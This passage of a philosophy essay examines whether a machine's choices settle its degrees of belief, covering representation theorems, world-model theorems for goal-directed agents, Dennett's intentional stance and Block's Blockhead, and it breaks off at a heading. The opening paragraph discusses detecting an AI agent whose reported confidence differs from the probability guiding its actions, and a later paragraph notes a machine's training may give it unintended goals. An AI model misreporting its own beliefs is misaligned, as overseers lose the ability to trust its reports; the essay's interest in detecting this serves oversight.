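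If the robot can talk, it would be quicker to ask how confident it is, but its answer might not be the probability that guides its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which is about language models, proves a result that could help to detect this mismatch. If an agent acts on the probability it reports, then once we know that probability, we should learn nothing more about what is true from its choices. Suppose the robot says "50%" every morning, and the long route always takes 25 minutes. If it takes the short route mainly on days when the bridge turns out to be open, it is using information that its answers leave out.

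### Learning what an agent expects from its goals

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage assumed that the chooser's preferences are consistent in various ways. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assumed instead that the agent is good at achieving goals. They proved that anyone who can see which action the agent would take for each goal can work out roughly how likely each outcome is to come next, given the present state of the world and what the agent does. They call this set of probabilities a "world model".

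The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the whole state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is its maximum failure rate.

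Suppose a gate opens with a probability of 0.7 whenever the robot pushes it, and closes again afterwards. The experimenter tells the robot to do one of two things:

- flash a green light, then push the gate ten times and have it open at most r times; or
- flash a red light, then push the gate ten times and have it open more than r times.

The colour of the light shows which goal the robot has chosen. If r is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so a perfect robot will flash red. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is about 62%, so it will flash green. Because it switches at 7, the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. Here r plays the same role as the length of the long route in the bridge example. The estimate is rough, because a perfect robot would switch at the same place for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

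Longer goals give better estimates. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the gate, the error is at most about 0.06 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. The same guarantee holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90% if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for the perfect agent could be more than four times P.

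Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve in its next step. If the robot has one chance to get through either of two gates, it needs to know which is more likely to open, but not how likely. The robot at the bridge also makes a single choice, but there the experimenter could vary how much it stood to lose, whereas these goals are either achieved or not.

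Richens and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they were better for agents that could handle longer goals, improving at roughly the rate in the formula. These results are encouraging, but they come from a tiny environment.

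Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found a simpler set of goals that gives smaller errors as n grows. For example, the robot has to choose between making the gate open several times in a row and having it stay shut once. If the gate opens with probability 0.7, the chance of three openings in a row is 34%, the chance of four is 24%, and the chance of it staying shut once is 30%. A perfect robot will therefore choose three openings over the gate staying shut once, but not four. These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

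Cifuentes also extended the original result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Above that, an agent could satisfy the assumption by tossing a coin every time it chose a light, and we could infer nothing from its choices.

These theorems are of limited help with subjective probability. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, because an agent that was badly wrong about them would fail at its goals. But a robot that wrongly thinks the gate opens 90% of the time has a degree of belief of 0.9, whatever the true figure. For such cases, the paper has a version of the theorem that recovers the agent's own model, on the assumption that the agent does well by that model's standards. This version is closer to what Ramsey wanted, but it can't be used to prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes that it does. Neither version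 shows that the agent uses a model to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what it knows.

The original theorem also doesn't cover the bridge case, because it applies only to agents that can see the whole state of the world, and the robot can't see whether the bridge is open. Cifuentes allows for hidden states, but he recovers how the world tends to change, which is different from the robot's opinion about whether the bridge is open today. His goals also refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has.

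### When the surroundings change

A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature only while the machinery around it stays the same. *Math for AI safety* contrasts it with an agent that still succeeds after someone rearranges its surroundings. Such an agent would need to keep track of what causes what. An agent's beliefs about causes are often hard to infer from its ordinary behaviour.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learnt their exact success rates for ordinary patients, 40% for treatment A and 60% for treatment B, so it chooses B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure.

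The paper describes two causal models that the AI might have. They make the same predictions about everything that happens to ordinary patients, but different predictions about patients on the second drug. In one model, A would succeed for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. In the other, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose, and can work out only that it believes B's advantage over A to be somewhere between −40 and +80 percentage points.

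Evidence from more environments can narrow the range, but the range widens if the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients might be slightly wrong. If the AI's real goal might have nothing to do with the successes that the doctors record, we can't use its behaviour to rule out anything it might do for the new patients. Ramsey had the same difficulty in separating beliefs from desires.

In the medical example, the missing information is about what the AI is disposed to do. If the doctors can copy the AI, they can present the copy with a patient who takes the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. The AI presumably had an opinion about such patients before anyone tested it, which is a reason to define belief by dispositions rather than by past behaviour.

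Testing more choices is less helpful for finding out what the AI believes would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. The AI might believe that everyone who would recover on A would also recover on B, so choosing B harms nobody. Or it might believe that A and B work for entirely different people, so choosing B harms the 40% who would have recovered only on A. If its only goal is for as many ordinary patients as possible to recover, it will choose B in either case. The doctors can't find out which it believes by offering it a bet, because each patient gets only one treatment, so nobody could tell who had won.

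## Do a machine's dispositions settle which degrees of belief it has?

Even an experimenter who could put any choice she liked to a machine would need an argument to get from its choices to its beliefs. The usual argument relies on a representation theorem, which is a proof that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, we can describe him as maximising expected utility under some probabilities and utilities. Ramsey sketched a theorem of this kind, and Savage proved one in detail. For a machine, the argument goes:

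1. The machine's choices obey the axioms.
2. So there is exactly one set of probabilities that, with suitable utilities, makes each of its choices the one with the highest expected utility.
3. So those probabilities are its degrees of belief.

Each of these steps can fail.

### What the axioms demand

Some axioms require consistency. If a robot prefers the bridge to the ferry and the ferry to the tunnel, it should prefer the bridge to the tunnel. Suppes called these rationality axioms and separated them from structure axioms, which require certain things to exist. His test was to remove some of the possibilities and see whether the axiom still holds. A robot that ranks three routes consistently will still be consistent if one of them closes, so this axiom passes the test.

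Five of Savage's seven axioms pass, but two don't. One requires the chooser to prefer some outcomes to others. The other requires that the chooser can divide the possibilities as finely as we like, which Savage assumes when he uses coin tosses. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can distinguish only a finite number of events, so it can't satisfy this axiom however sensibly it chooses.

Without that axiom, a machine's dispositions may not determine a single set of probabilities. Suppose a bridge can be fully open, down to one lane, or closed. A robot treats "fully open" as more likely than "one lane", and "one lane" as more likely than "closed", but it also treats "fully open" as less likely than the other two together. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would fit, and so would 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05. We can infer only that its degree of belief in "fully open" is between 1/3 and 1/2.

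More comparisons would narrow the range, but the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Ten basic possibilities combine into 1,024 events, which form more than half a million pairs.

### One switch, several explanations

The delivery robot's switch at 25 minutes gives a degree of belief of 1/2 only if a trip to a closed bridge costs it 40 minutes. But suppose a failed trip also annoys the customer, and the robot counts this as another 15 minutes. A failed trip then costs 55, and the robot is indifferent when

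25 = 10p + 55(1 − p),

so p = 2/3. This is the same trade-off between beliefs and desires as with the robot that delivered soup.

Ramsey's coin can distinguish between these two explanations. The experimenter offers the robot a certain 30-minute journey, or a toss that gives it a 10-minute journey on heads and a failed trip on tails. If a failed trip counts as 40 minutes, the toss averages 25 minutes and the robot will take it. If a failed trip counts as 55 minutes, the toss averages 32.5 and the robot will choose the certain journey.

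This test assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Elliott (2019) points out in *Betting against the Zen Monk* that most rival theories keep the basic structure of expected utility theory and add something to it, such as an attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious robot squares the probability of the better outcome before using it. If it treats a failed trip as equivalent to 40 minutes, it treats the short route as equivalent to 40 − 30p² minutes, so it switches at 25 minutes if p is about 0.71. It treats the coin toss as equivalent to 40 − 30 × 0.25 = 32.5 minutes. An experimenter who assumed expected utility would wrongly conclude that the robot treats a failed trip as equivalent to 55 minutes and that its degree of belief is 2/3. Further choices could reveal her mistake, because this kind of caution violates one of Savage's axioms.

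### When the cost depends on the bridge

The trade-off is much harder to remove if the cost of a minute depends on whether the bridge is open. Suppose the bridge closes only in floods, when people urgently need their deliveries. Compare two robots:

- The plain robot believes to degree 1/2 that the bridge is open. A minute always costs it 1.
- The flood robot believes to degree 2/3 that the bridge is open. A minute costs it 1 if the bridge is open and 2 if it is closed.

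Take any option that lasts x minutes if the bridge is open and y minutes if it is closed. The expected costs are

plain robot: x/2 + y/2

flood robot: (2/3)x + (1/3)(2y) = (4/3)(x/2 + y/2).

The flood robot's cost is always 4/3 of the plain robot's, so the two robots rank all such options in the same order. No choice of route, bet on the bridge or coin toss will distinguish them. We can construct a similar pair for any chooser by raising the probability of a state and reducing the utilities in that state to compensate.

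New evidence doesn't make the robots behave differently either. Suppose both receive a flood report that is four times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. The plain robot's degree of belief that the bridge is open falls from 1/2 to 1/5, and the flood robot's falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Both now switch routes at 34 minutes.

Savage's method of comparing an event with sequences of coin tosses would give 1/2 for both robots. It assumes that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world, which is false for the flood robot. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems all make this assumption, so they can't correctly describe anyone whose utilities depend on the state of the world. That arguably includes most people. The theorem therefore shows that only one set of probabilities fits the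 robot's choices if its utilities don't depend on the state, but we can't use its choices among these options to check whether they do.

An experimenter with enough power could get round this by letting a coin decide whether there is a flood. She could offer these options:

- Heads, the bridge is open and the trip takes 30 minutes. Tails, there is a flood and it takes 10.
- Heads, the bridge is open and the trip takes 10 minutes. Tails, there is a flood and it takes 25.

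The average costs are 20 and 17.5 for the plain robot, and 25 and 30 for the flood robot, so the robots will choose differently. This test is possible in a simulated city, as long as the robot believes that the coin controls the weather. But the experimenter is then asking the robot to choose between worlds, and Ramsey thought that offering such a choice would take the power of the Almighty.

### A scale from 1 to 10

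These descriptions of the robots all use probabilities, but they don't have to. Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the chooser maximises expected utility.

For example, we could measure the plain robot's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. It would then believe to degree 5.5 that the bridge is open and to degree 5.5 that it is closed. These add up to 11, but certainty is 10, so they break the addition rule. If we also say that the robot subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before working out its expected time, this description predicts the same choices as the one that uses probabilities.

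Meacham and Weisberg give a stranger scale, which replaces each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. It keeps the probabilities in the same order but preserves very little else. A probability of 1/2 becomes 0, 3/4 becomes 2, and an impossible event gets −1.

Zynda responded that descriptions that fit the same preferences describe the same state of mind, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature, and that only the features they share are real. On this view, it can be a fact that the robot thinks one event more likely than another, but not that it thinks the event much more likely.

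Meacham and Weisberg object that we need facts about how much more likely a person thinks one thing is than another. People would decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap in confidence seems to explain the difference in speed. On Zynda's view, it also makes no sense to say that Anna is more confident of rain than Ben is.

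Elliott has a way to keep the sizes. Suppose a bet has a good outcome if a claim is true and a bad one if it is false. Then in expected utility theory,

degree of belief in the claim = (value of the bet − value of the bad outcome) / (value of the good outcome − value of the bad outcome).

For the plain robot, the short route is as good as a trip that is certain to take 25 minutes, which is halfway from 40 to 10. It is still halfway if we measure confidence from 1 to 10. This is a good reason to use a scale from 0 to 1, and it lets us compare one robot with another. But the formula needs the values of the outcomes, so we can't use it to tell whether a robot is the plain robot or the flood robot.

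### Describing a believer and being one

Even if we could rule out every rival description, we would still have to show that the one left is true of the machine, and not just a convenient way to predict it. Meacham and Weisberg remark that describing a cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one.

They also imagine that a blow on the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences among actions stay the same. He is now confident that a plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem would still assign him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

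A behaviourist could reply that this is impossible, since a belief that never affects what Holmes does isn't a belief. That may be right, but it is an assumption about belief that isn't part of the theorem.

For example, suppose one part of a robot estimates that the bridge is open with probability 0.8, but because of a programming error, the part that plans routes reads this as the probability that the bridge is closed. The robot then acts as if its degree of belief that the bridge is open were 0.2. A report of floods lowers the estimate to 0.3, which makes the robot more inclined to take the bridge. Its choices at any moment are consistent, so the theorem assigns it a degree of belief of 0.2 before the report and 0.7 after it. An engineer would probably say that the robot's opinions were sensible and that a fault made it act against them.

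Meacham and Weisberg argue that the step from description to belief faces a dilemma. If it is a claim about how minds work, it needs evidence. People's choices don't reliably obey the axioms, so we can't learn much from studies of people about the minds of creatures whose choices do. If instead we define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem gives, the step is true by definition but no longer interesting, because we have changed what the term means. Nothing could then count as acting against its own beliefs, so even the robot with the programming error would count as working perfectly.

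The shortage of evidence is less serious for machines, because engineers can build one that obeys the rationality axioms and study how it works. But they would then be relying on more than its choices. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also thinks the theorems give no reason to identify the probabilities they construct with anyone's degrees of belief. He prefers to start with Joyce's argument about accuracy, which doesn't mention choices, and work from there towards rules for choosing.

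### The monk who prefers nothing

In 2007, the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences. He looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he wouldn't care whether he won a bet on it. If such a monk is possible, then degrees of belief can't just be patterns of preference.

We can make a robot indifferent between routes by setting its penalty for each minute to zero. It still watches the river and lowers its estimate of the probability that the bridge is open when the water rises, but every route now has the same expected penalty, whatever it believes. Elliott considers two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different beliefs but no preferences, so nobody could work out from their preferences which monk was which.

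One reply is that nobody could be indifferent to everything, because even a monk would rather not be kicked. Elliott thinks this misses the point, because even creatures with plenty of preferences may not have enough to settle what they believe, as with the robot that made only a few comparisons between states of the bridge.

Elliott accepts that present preferences don't always settle degrees of belief, but he doubts that Ramsey or Savage thought they did. Ramsey treated the strength of a belief as a partial cause of our preferences, so it can't be identical to them. Both men's axioms also rule out a chooser who prefers no option to any other. Their theories described how to measure beliefs in favourable cases and don't imply that there are no beliefs in other cases, just as a method of weighing things on scales doesn't imply that objects in orbit have no mass.

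We could also appeal to what the monk would choose if he started to care. For the robot, an engineer can set the penalty for each minute back to 1 and see when it switches routes. This works if the robot stores its goals separately from its estimates. If one trained network produces all of its behaviour, changing its goals might also change its beliefs, and the engineer would then be measuring different beliefs.

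### Making sense of Karl

We could also use more than a machine's choices to work out its degrees of belief. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and wants. Elliott focuses on two of Lewis's principles. According to the principle of rationalisation, we should prefer beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour sensible. According to the principle of charity, we should prefer beliefs that would be reasonable given all the evidence Karl has had, and desires that make sense for the kind of creature he is and the life he has led.

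We can use the principle of charity to distinguish between some monks who have no preferences. If Zee has seen the bridge open every day for a year and Zed has seen it closed, we should attribute different beliefs to them. The principle is less helpful if they have seen the same things but started with different opinions.

It also gives us some grounds for choosing between the plain robot and the flood robot. Suppose the robot in front of us has found the bridge open on seven days out of ten. A version of Carnap's formula for two possibilities gives

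(7 + λ/2) / (10 + λ),

which is 2/3 if λ = 2 and about 0.57 if λ = 20. The formula starts from an even split and never gives 1/2 after this evidence. To have a degree of belief of 1/2 now, the robot would probably have had to start out thinking that the bridge was usually closed. So the evidence is a reason to attribute a belief of 2/3, as in the flood robot. But we would then have to say that a minute costs it twice as much when the bridge is closed, and its designers may have had no such thing in mind. With a belief of 0.57, a minute would have to cost about 1.3 times as much. We can make its beliefs more reasonable only by making its desires more complicated.

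The robot with the programming error raises a similar problem. If we want its actions to make sense, we should say it takes reports of floods as a sign that the bridge is open. If we want its beliefs to fit the evidence, we should say it believes the right thing and acts on it badly. Elliott notes that Lewis didn't make clear how to weigh the principles when they conflict.

Lewis said that if two interpretations of Karl ever satisfied all the principles perfectly, he would conclude that we had missed a principle. That is a statement of faith, and it doesn't cover cases like these, in which every interpretation is a compromise among the principles.

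Charity is also riskier with machines than with people. We know roughly what humans want, because we are human and know how other people live. We might guess that a robot wants what its designers intended, but its training may have given it a different goal. If we always attribute reasonable beliefs to a machine, we will be slow to notice when it is badly calibrated. Lewis's method still improves on the argument from representation theorems, because it requires a degree of belief to fit what the machine has seen as well as what it does.

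### Intervals

The robot might also have no exact degree of belief. Good took probability judgements to be comparisons between beliefs, but in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) he didn't assume that a person can compare every pair or that every belief has a number.

Suppose a robot can bet that a bridge is open or bet on which ball will be drawn from an urn of ten, numbered 1 to 10. It would rather bet on the bridge being open than on balls 1 to 4, and would rather bet on balls 1 to 6 than on the bridge being open. It has no settled preference between the bridge being open and balls 1 to 5. We can then say that its degree of belief that the bridge is open is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6, without giving an exact number. Suppes thought that exact numbers were a harmless idealisation in geometry but not in the study of belief, for which he thought the inexact results of meteorology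 were a better model.

With this interval, and a failed trip that takes 40 minutes, the expected time for the short route is between 22 and 28 minutes. The robot should choose the long route if that takes less than 22 minutes and the short route if the long one takes more than 28. In between, its beliefs don't settle which route to take, but it still has to choose. If it then chooses the short route only when the long one takes more than 25 minutes, its choices will match those of a robot with a degree of belief of exactly 1/2.

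A different way of breaking ties would be easier to detect. Suppose the robot sticks with the route it took last unless the other is clearly better. It then leaves the long route only when that route takes more than 28 minutes, and returns to it only when it takes less than 22. This robot has no settled preference between the short route and a journey of either 23 or 27 minutes, but it prefers 23 minutes to 27. If we count a lack of preference as indifference, the robot breaks Ramsey's axiom about equivalent options, though it isn't doing anything foolish.

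An interval should describe the robot's own lack of a settled opinion, not the experimenter's ignorance. If she can't tell whether its degree of belief is 1/2 or 2/3, she can only estimate it with an interval, but the robot may still have an exact degree of belief.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

Intervals can represent gaps in a machine's opinions, but not contradictions between those opinions. People contradict themselves fairly often. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of someone who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although both trips save $10.

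A machine can have a similar fault if its parts use different probabilities for the same event. Suppose the robot's route planner acts on a probability of 0.5 that the bridge is open, while the program that warns customers about delays acts on 0.8. A bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is open from the planner for 50p, and sell the same ticket to the warning program for 80p. The robot as a whole would lose 30p whether or not the bridge was open.

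We can measure incoherence by this guaranteed loss, as long as we fix the size of the bets. If the two probabilities were 0.50 and 0.51, the loss would be only 1p, and saying that the robot's degree of belief was about 0.5 would do little harm. Another measure is how far we would have to move the numbers to make them coherent. For 0.5 and 0.8, the best compromise is 0.65, which moves each number by 0.15.

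Neither measure has an obvious cut-off. Meacham and Weisberg point out that if we use "approximately" loosely enough, everyone approximately maximises expected utility. They think such a description is worthwhile only if no equally simple one is more accurate, and they argue that psychologists have found better ones for people. Describing the divided robot as having a single degree of belief fails the same test. If it acted on 0.65, it would switch routes when the long one took 20.5 minutes, but the planner switches at 25. We can predict the robot's behaviour better by giving the planner and the warning program a degree of belief each.

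## What separates a believer from a device that only behaves like one?

If we can attribute a degree of belief to a route planner because doing so helps us predict what it will do, we may have to attribute beliefs to much simpler machines too. McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, willingly accepted this, arguing in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even a thermostat has beliefs.

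McCarthy asked separately whether it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something and whether it is useful to say so. He thought it was legitimate if the statement gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when the room is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. It also doesn't have to understand the idea of "too cold", because those words belong to our language.

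He admitted that this was partly a provocation, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. But he found such talk helpful when the upstairs of his own house got too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. It turned out that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but a valve was stuck, so neither thermostat was mistaken.

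McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs but no degrees of belief. It never compares the harm of heating a warm room with the harm of not heating a cold one, so a number between 0 and 1 wouldn't describe anything it does.

### Conditions for a good description

McCarthy thought it was impossible to define belief for all machines by describing their structure. He proposed judging a whole set of beliefs at once instead. A good set should meet these conditions, among others:

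- It is as consistent as possible and includes the obvious consequences of its members.
- It changes in a reasonable way, for example in response to observations or messages.
- Together with the machine's goals, it accounts for as much of the machine's behaviour as possible.
- It includes whatever the machine asserts, unless we think the machine has a reason to lie.
- It contains no more beliefs than we need.

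On McCarthy's account, a machine believes something if every reasonably good way of assigning beliefs to it includes that belief. He compared assigning beliefs to breaking a cipher. A codebreaker can rarely prove that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short.

That may be true of outright beliefs, but the plain robot and the flood robot made all the same choices even though their degrees of belief were 1/2 and 2/3. McCarthy's rule would let us say only what the two descriptions share, such as that the robot thinks the bridge is at least as likely to be open as closed.

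McCarthy wanted to ascribe fewer beliefs, partly to avoid ascribing any to stones, which don't change or do anything. But a stone that comes loose on a hillside rolls down, and we could say that it wants to reach the bottom and believes that rolling will get it there. If having beliefs takes only dispositions, we need a reason not to say this.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes the three ways of predicting things that he distinguished:

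- **The physical stance** applies the laws of physics. We can predict a diver's path to the water from what we know about how objects of her size and mass fall.
- **The design stance** assumes that parts will do what they are for. We can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because we know what the circulatory system does.
- **The intentional stance** attributes beliefs and desires and assumes that the believer will act rationally. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, we can connect all this by saying that she believes a hurricane may be coming.

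For Dennett, something has beliefs if its behaviour is complicated from the physical and design stances but fairly simple and predictable from the intentional stance. A stone doesn't qualify, because we can predict its path just as simply from physics. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program does qualify, although many people find this hard to believe.

A critic could say that this makes belief a convenience for the person making the prediction, like the imaginary teller in the cash machine. Dennett replied that the patterns are real. The encyclopedia compares beliefs to the equator. We can truly say that the Congo is on the equator, even though no red stripe runs through it.

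Suppose we have a record of which route the delivery robot took on each of 365 days. We could copy out all 365 entries, or we could write that the robot uses the river's height to estimate how likely the bridge is to be open, then takes whichever route is quicker on average. If this short description gets 360 of the entries right, and does equally well next year, it has captured a pattern in the robot's behaviour that would be there even if nobody had noticed it.

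Someone who had the robot's complete program might not need the description, because she could simulate the robot to work out its every move. McCarthy replied that a simulation might be a billion times too slow, and that no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about what the program does.

McCarthy also imagined robots living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. These robots know the rule and how their world began, so they can simulate its history. But the simulations run more slowly than the world, so the simulations never catch up with the present. No cleverer method could predict every robot, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. He claimed, without a proof, that robots competing in this world would have to predict each other by attributing beliefs and goals.

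This is a good argument that anyone living among other complicated agents needs the intentional stance. It is a less convincing argument that the agents really have beliefs, since a spectator outside the grid with a faster computer could predict their actions without the stance. Dennett could answer that she would still be missing the pattern, even if she never made a wrong prediction.

### A robot and a stone in the same town

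"Simple" and "predictable" are vague words, and people have tried to replace them with a calculation. In 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed comparing how well a goal-seeking model and a plain input-output model predict a system. We can make a comparison of this kind with the same rule that the urn machine used:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour given a goal-seeker) / P(behaviour given a device)

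"Odds" here means the odds that the system is a goal-seeker and not a device. Suppose a town's streets form a grid, with four exits from every junction. We put a robot at ten different junctions and note which exit it takes from each. The models are as follows:

- The goal-seeker is heading for one of 100 junctions, all equally likely. It always takes an exit that brings it closer, and chooses at random if there are two.
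- The device has an even chance of being one of two kinds. It may always leave by the same side, such as the south, with each side equally likely. Or it may follow a table that lists an exit for each junction, with all tables equally likely.

The robot moves towards the bridge every time, leaving some junctions by one side and some by another. None of the ten junctions is directly in line with the bridge, so at each one two exits would have brought the robot closer. If the bridge is its goal, the chance of these ten moves is (1/2)¹⁰. The prior chance that the bridge was the goal was 1 in 100, so under the goal-seeking model the moves have a probability of at least 1/100 × (1/2)¹⁰. Under the other model, the robot can only have been following a table, and the probability is 1/2 × (1/4)¹⁰.

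Now we put a stone at ten junctions, each on a different north–south street. The town is on a slope, so the stone always rolls south. One kind of device also always goes south, and it had a probability of 1/8. A goal-seeker would have had a second exit at nine or more of the junctions, so the chance that it would go south every time is at most (1/2)⁹, whatever its goal.

| | The robot's moves | The stone's moves |
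|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | at least 1 in 102,400 | at most 1 in 512 |
| Device | 1 in 2,097,152 | at least 1 in 8 |

If the odds were even at the start, they are now at least 20 to 1 that the robot is a goal-seeker and at least 64 to 1 that the stone is a device. We can still say that the stone wants to go downhill, but our predictions of it will be less accurate if we do.

The result depends on which goals and rules we allow. If one possible goal is "to leave every junction by the south", the goal-seeking model can predict the stone perfectly. We can describe anything as wanting to do exactly what it does in the same way, so we have to give little weight to goals that merely copy the behaviour. But we could also give the device model a rule such as "take an exit that leads closer to the bridge", and it would then predict the robot as well as the goal-seeking model does. The calculation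 makes our assumptions explicit, but we still have to choose them ourselves.

It also detects goals but not beliefs, because everything in this town stays where it is. Beliefs become useful for prediction when they can be false. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes a nursing robot that knows which drawer holds a patient's pills, until someone moves them while it is away. If the robot goes to the old drawer and then asks whether anybody has moved the pills, their actual location doesn't explain its behaviour, so we have to mention where it thinks they are.

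We could look for degrees of belief in a similar way. The robot might search the old drawer longer if it saw the pills there an hour ago than if it saw them last month, and give up sooner when a patient is in a hurry. If so, assigning a number to its confidence would improve our predictions of what it does.

Other philosophers look for the difference inside the system. Fred Dretske considered marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north tends downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is toxic to them. The magnets' function is to indicate where the water is safe, but they can indicate the wrong direction. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north tends upwards, will swim towards the oxygen. Dretske still didn't think the bacteria had beliefs, because he thought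 a believer needed many such systems, working together and acquired partly by learning. He didn't say how many, because he considered that a question about words. McCarthy's thermostat would fail this test too, since it has only one such system and doesn't learn.

### A machine with an answer for everything

A stone does too little to count as a believer, but a machine could do everything a believer does and still not seem to believe anything. In 1956, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, raised the possibility of a machine that stores a reply to everything anybody might say to it. Good set this machine aside as impracticable, and added that thinking was presumably more than the use of memory.

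In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block used this machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he meant roughly having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. A later paper of his, included in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, gives a more everyday example. The same arm movements may be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on what is going on in the person's mind.

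Block began by improving the view he was going to attack. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style isn't human. Block's improved version therefore leaves out the judges and counts a machine as intelligent if it is able to respond sensibly to anything anyone might type, including things nobody ever does type. He said "able" because an intelligent machine might have reasons not to show its intelligence.

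The usual objections to behaviourism don't refute this view. A good enough actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any. But it is hard to imagine someone with no intelligence pretending perfectly to be intelligent, because the pretence would take intelligence. Block needed a different kind of example, and the machine with stored answers was it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways.
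2. So there could be a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every such conversation.
3. This machine would be able to respond sensibly to anything anyone typed.
4. But it wouldn't be intelligent, because it would only be looking up replies that its programmers had written.
5. So the ability to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that the first step relies on there being a finite number of grammatical sentences that fit into a given time. The machine is now usually called Blockhead, although Block didn't choose the name.

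Blockhead has to look up the whole conversation so far, not just the last message, because the right answer to "Are you sure?" depends on whether the previous question was about rain or prime numbers. Blockhead can also appear to have degrees of belief. Some entries would give the chance of rain as 30%, and the entry for the same conversation with a mention of dark clouds added would give 70%. If its programmers were careful, nobody could make a Dutch book against it.

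Block thought a being could be intelligent without thinking the way humans do. He imagined that we befriend some Martians, read their journals, enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work very differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent. He concluded only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't involve intelligence.

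### Could anyone build it?

One reply is that Blockhead is physically impossible. With a 30-key keyboard and messages of 100 characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, possible first messages. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real machine that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

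This is a good reason to treat sensible conversation as evidence of thought. But it doesn't establish that thought consists in the ability to converse, because a definition must also hold in imaginary cases. Behaviourists can hardly object to imaginary cases in general, since they ask us to imagine aliens like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer whose insides are unknown.

A table is possible for narrow subjects. If the urn machine never sees more than 20 balls, there are 2,097,151 possible sequences of red and white, including the empty one. An engineer could run the counter on all of them and store the results in a file small enough for any phone. The row for "red, red" would contain 0.8, and the row for "red, red, white" 0.57. The table would give the same answers as the counter, so nobody could tell them apart from outside.

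### Changing one belief

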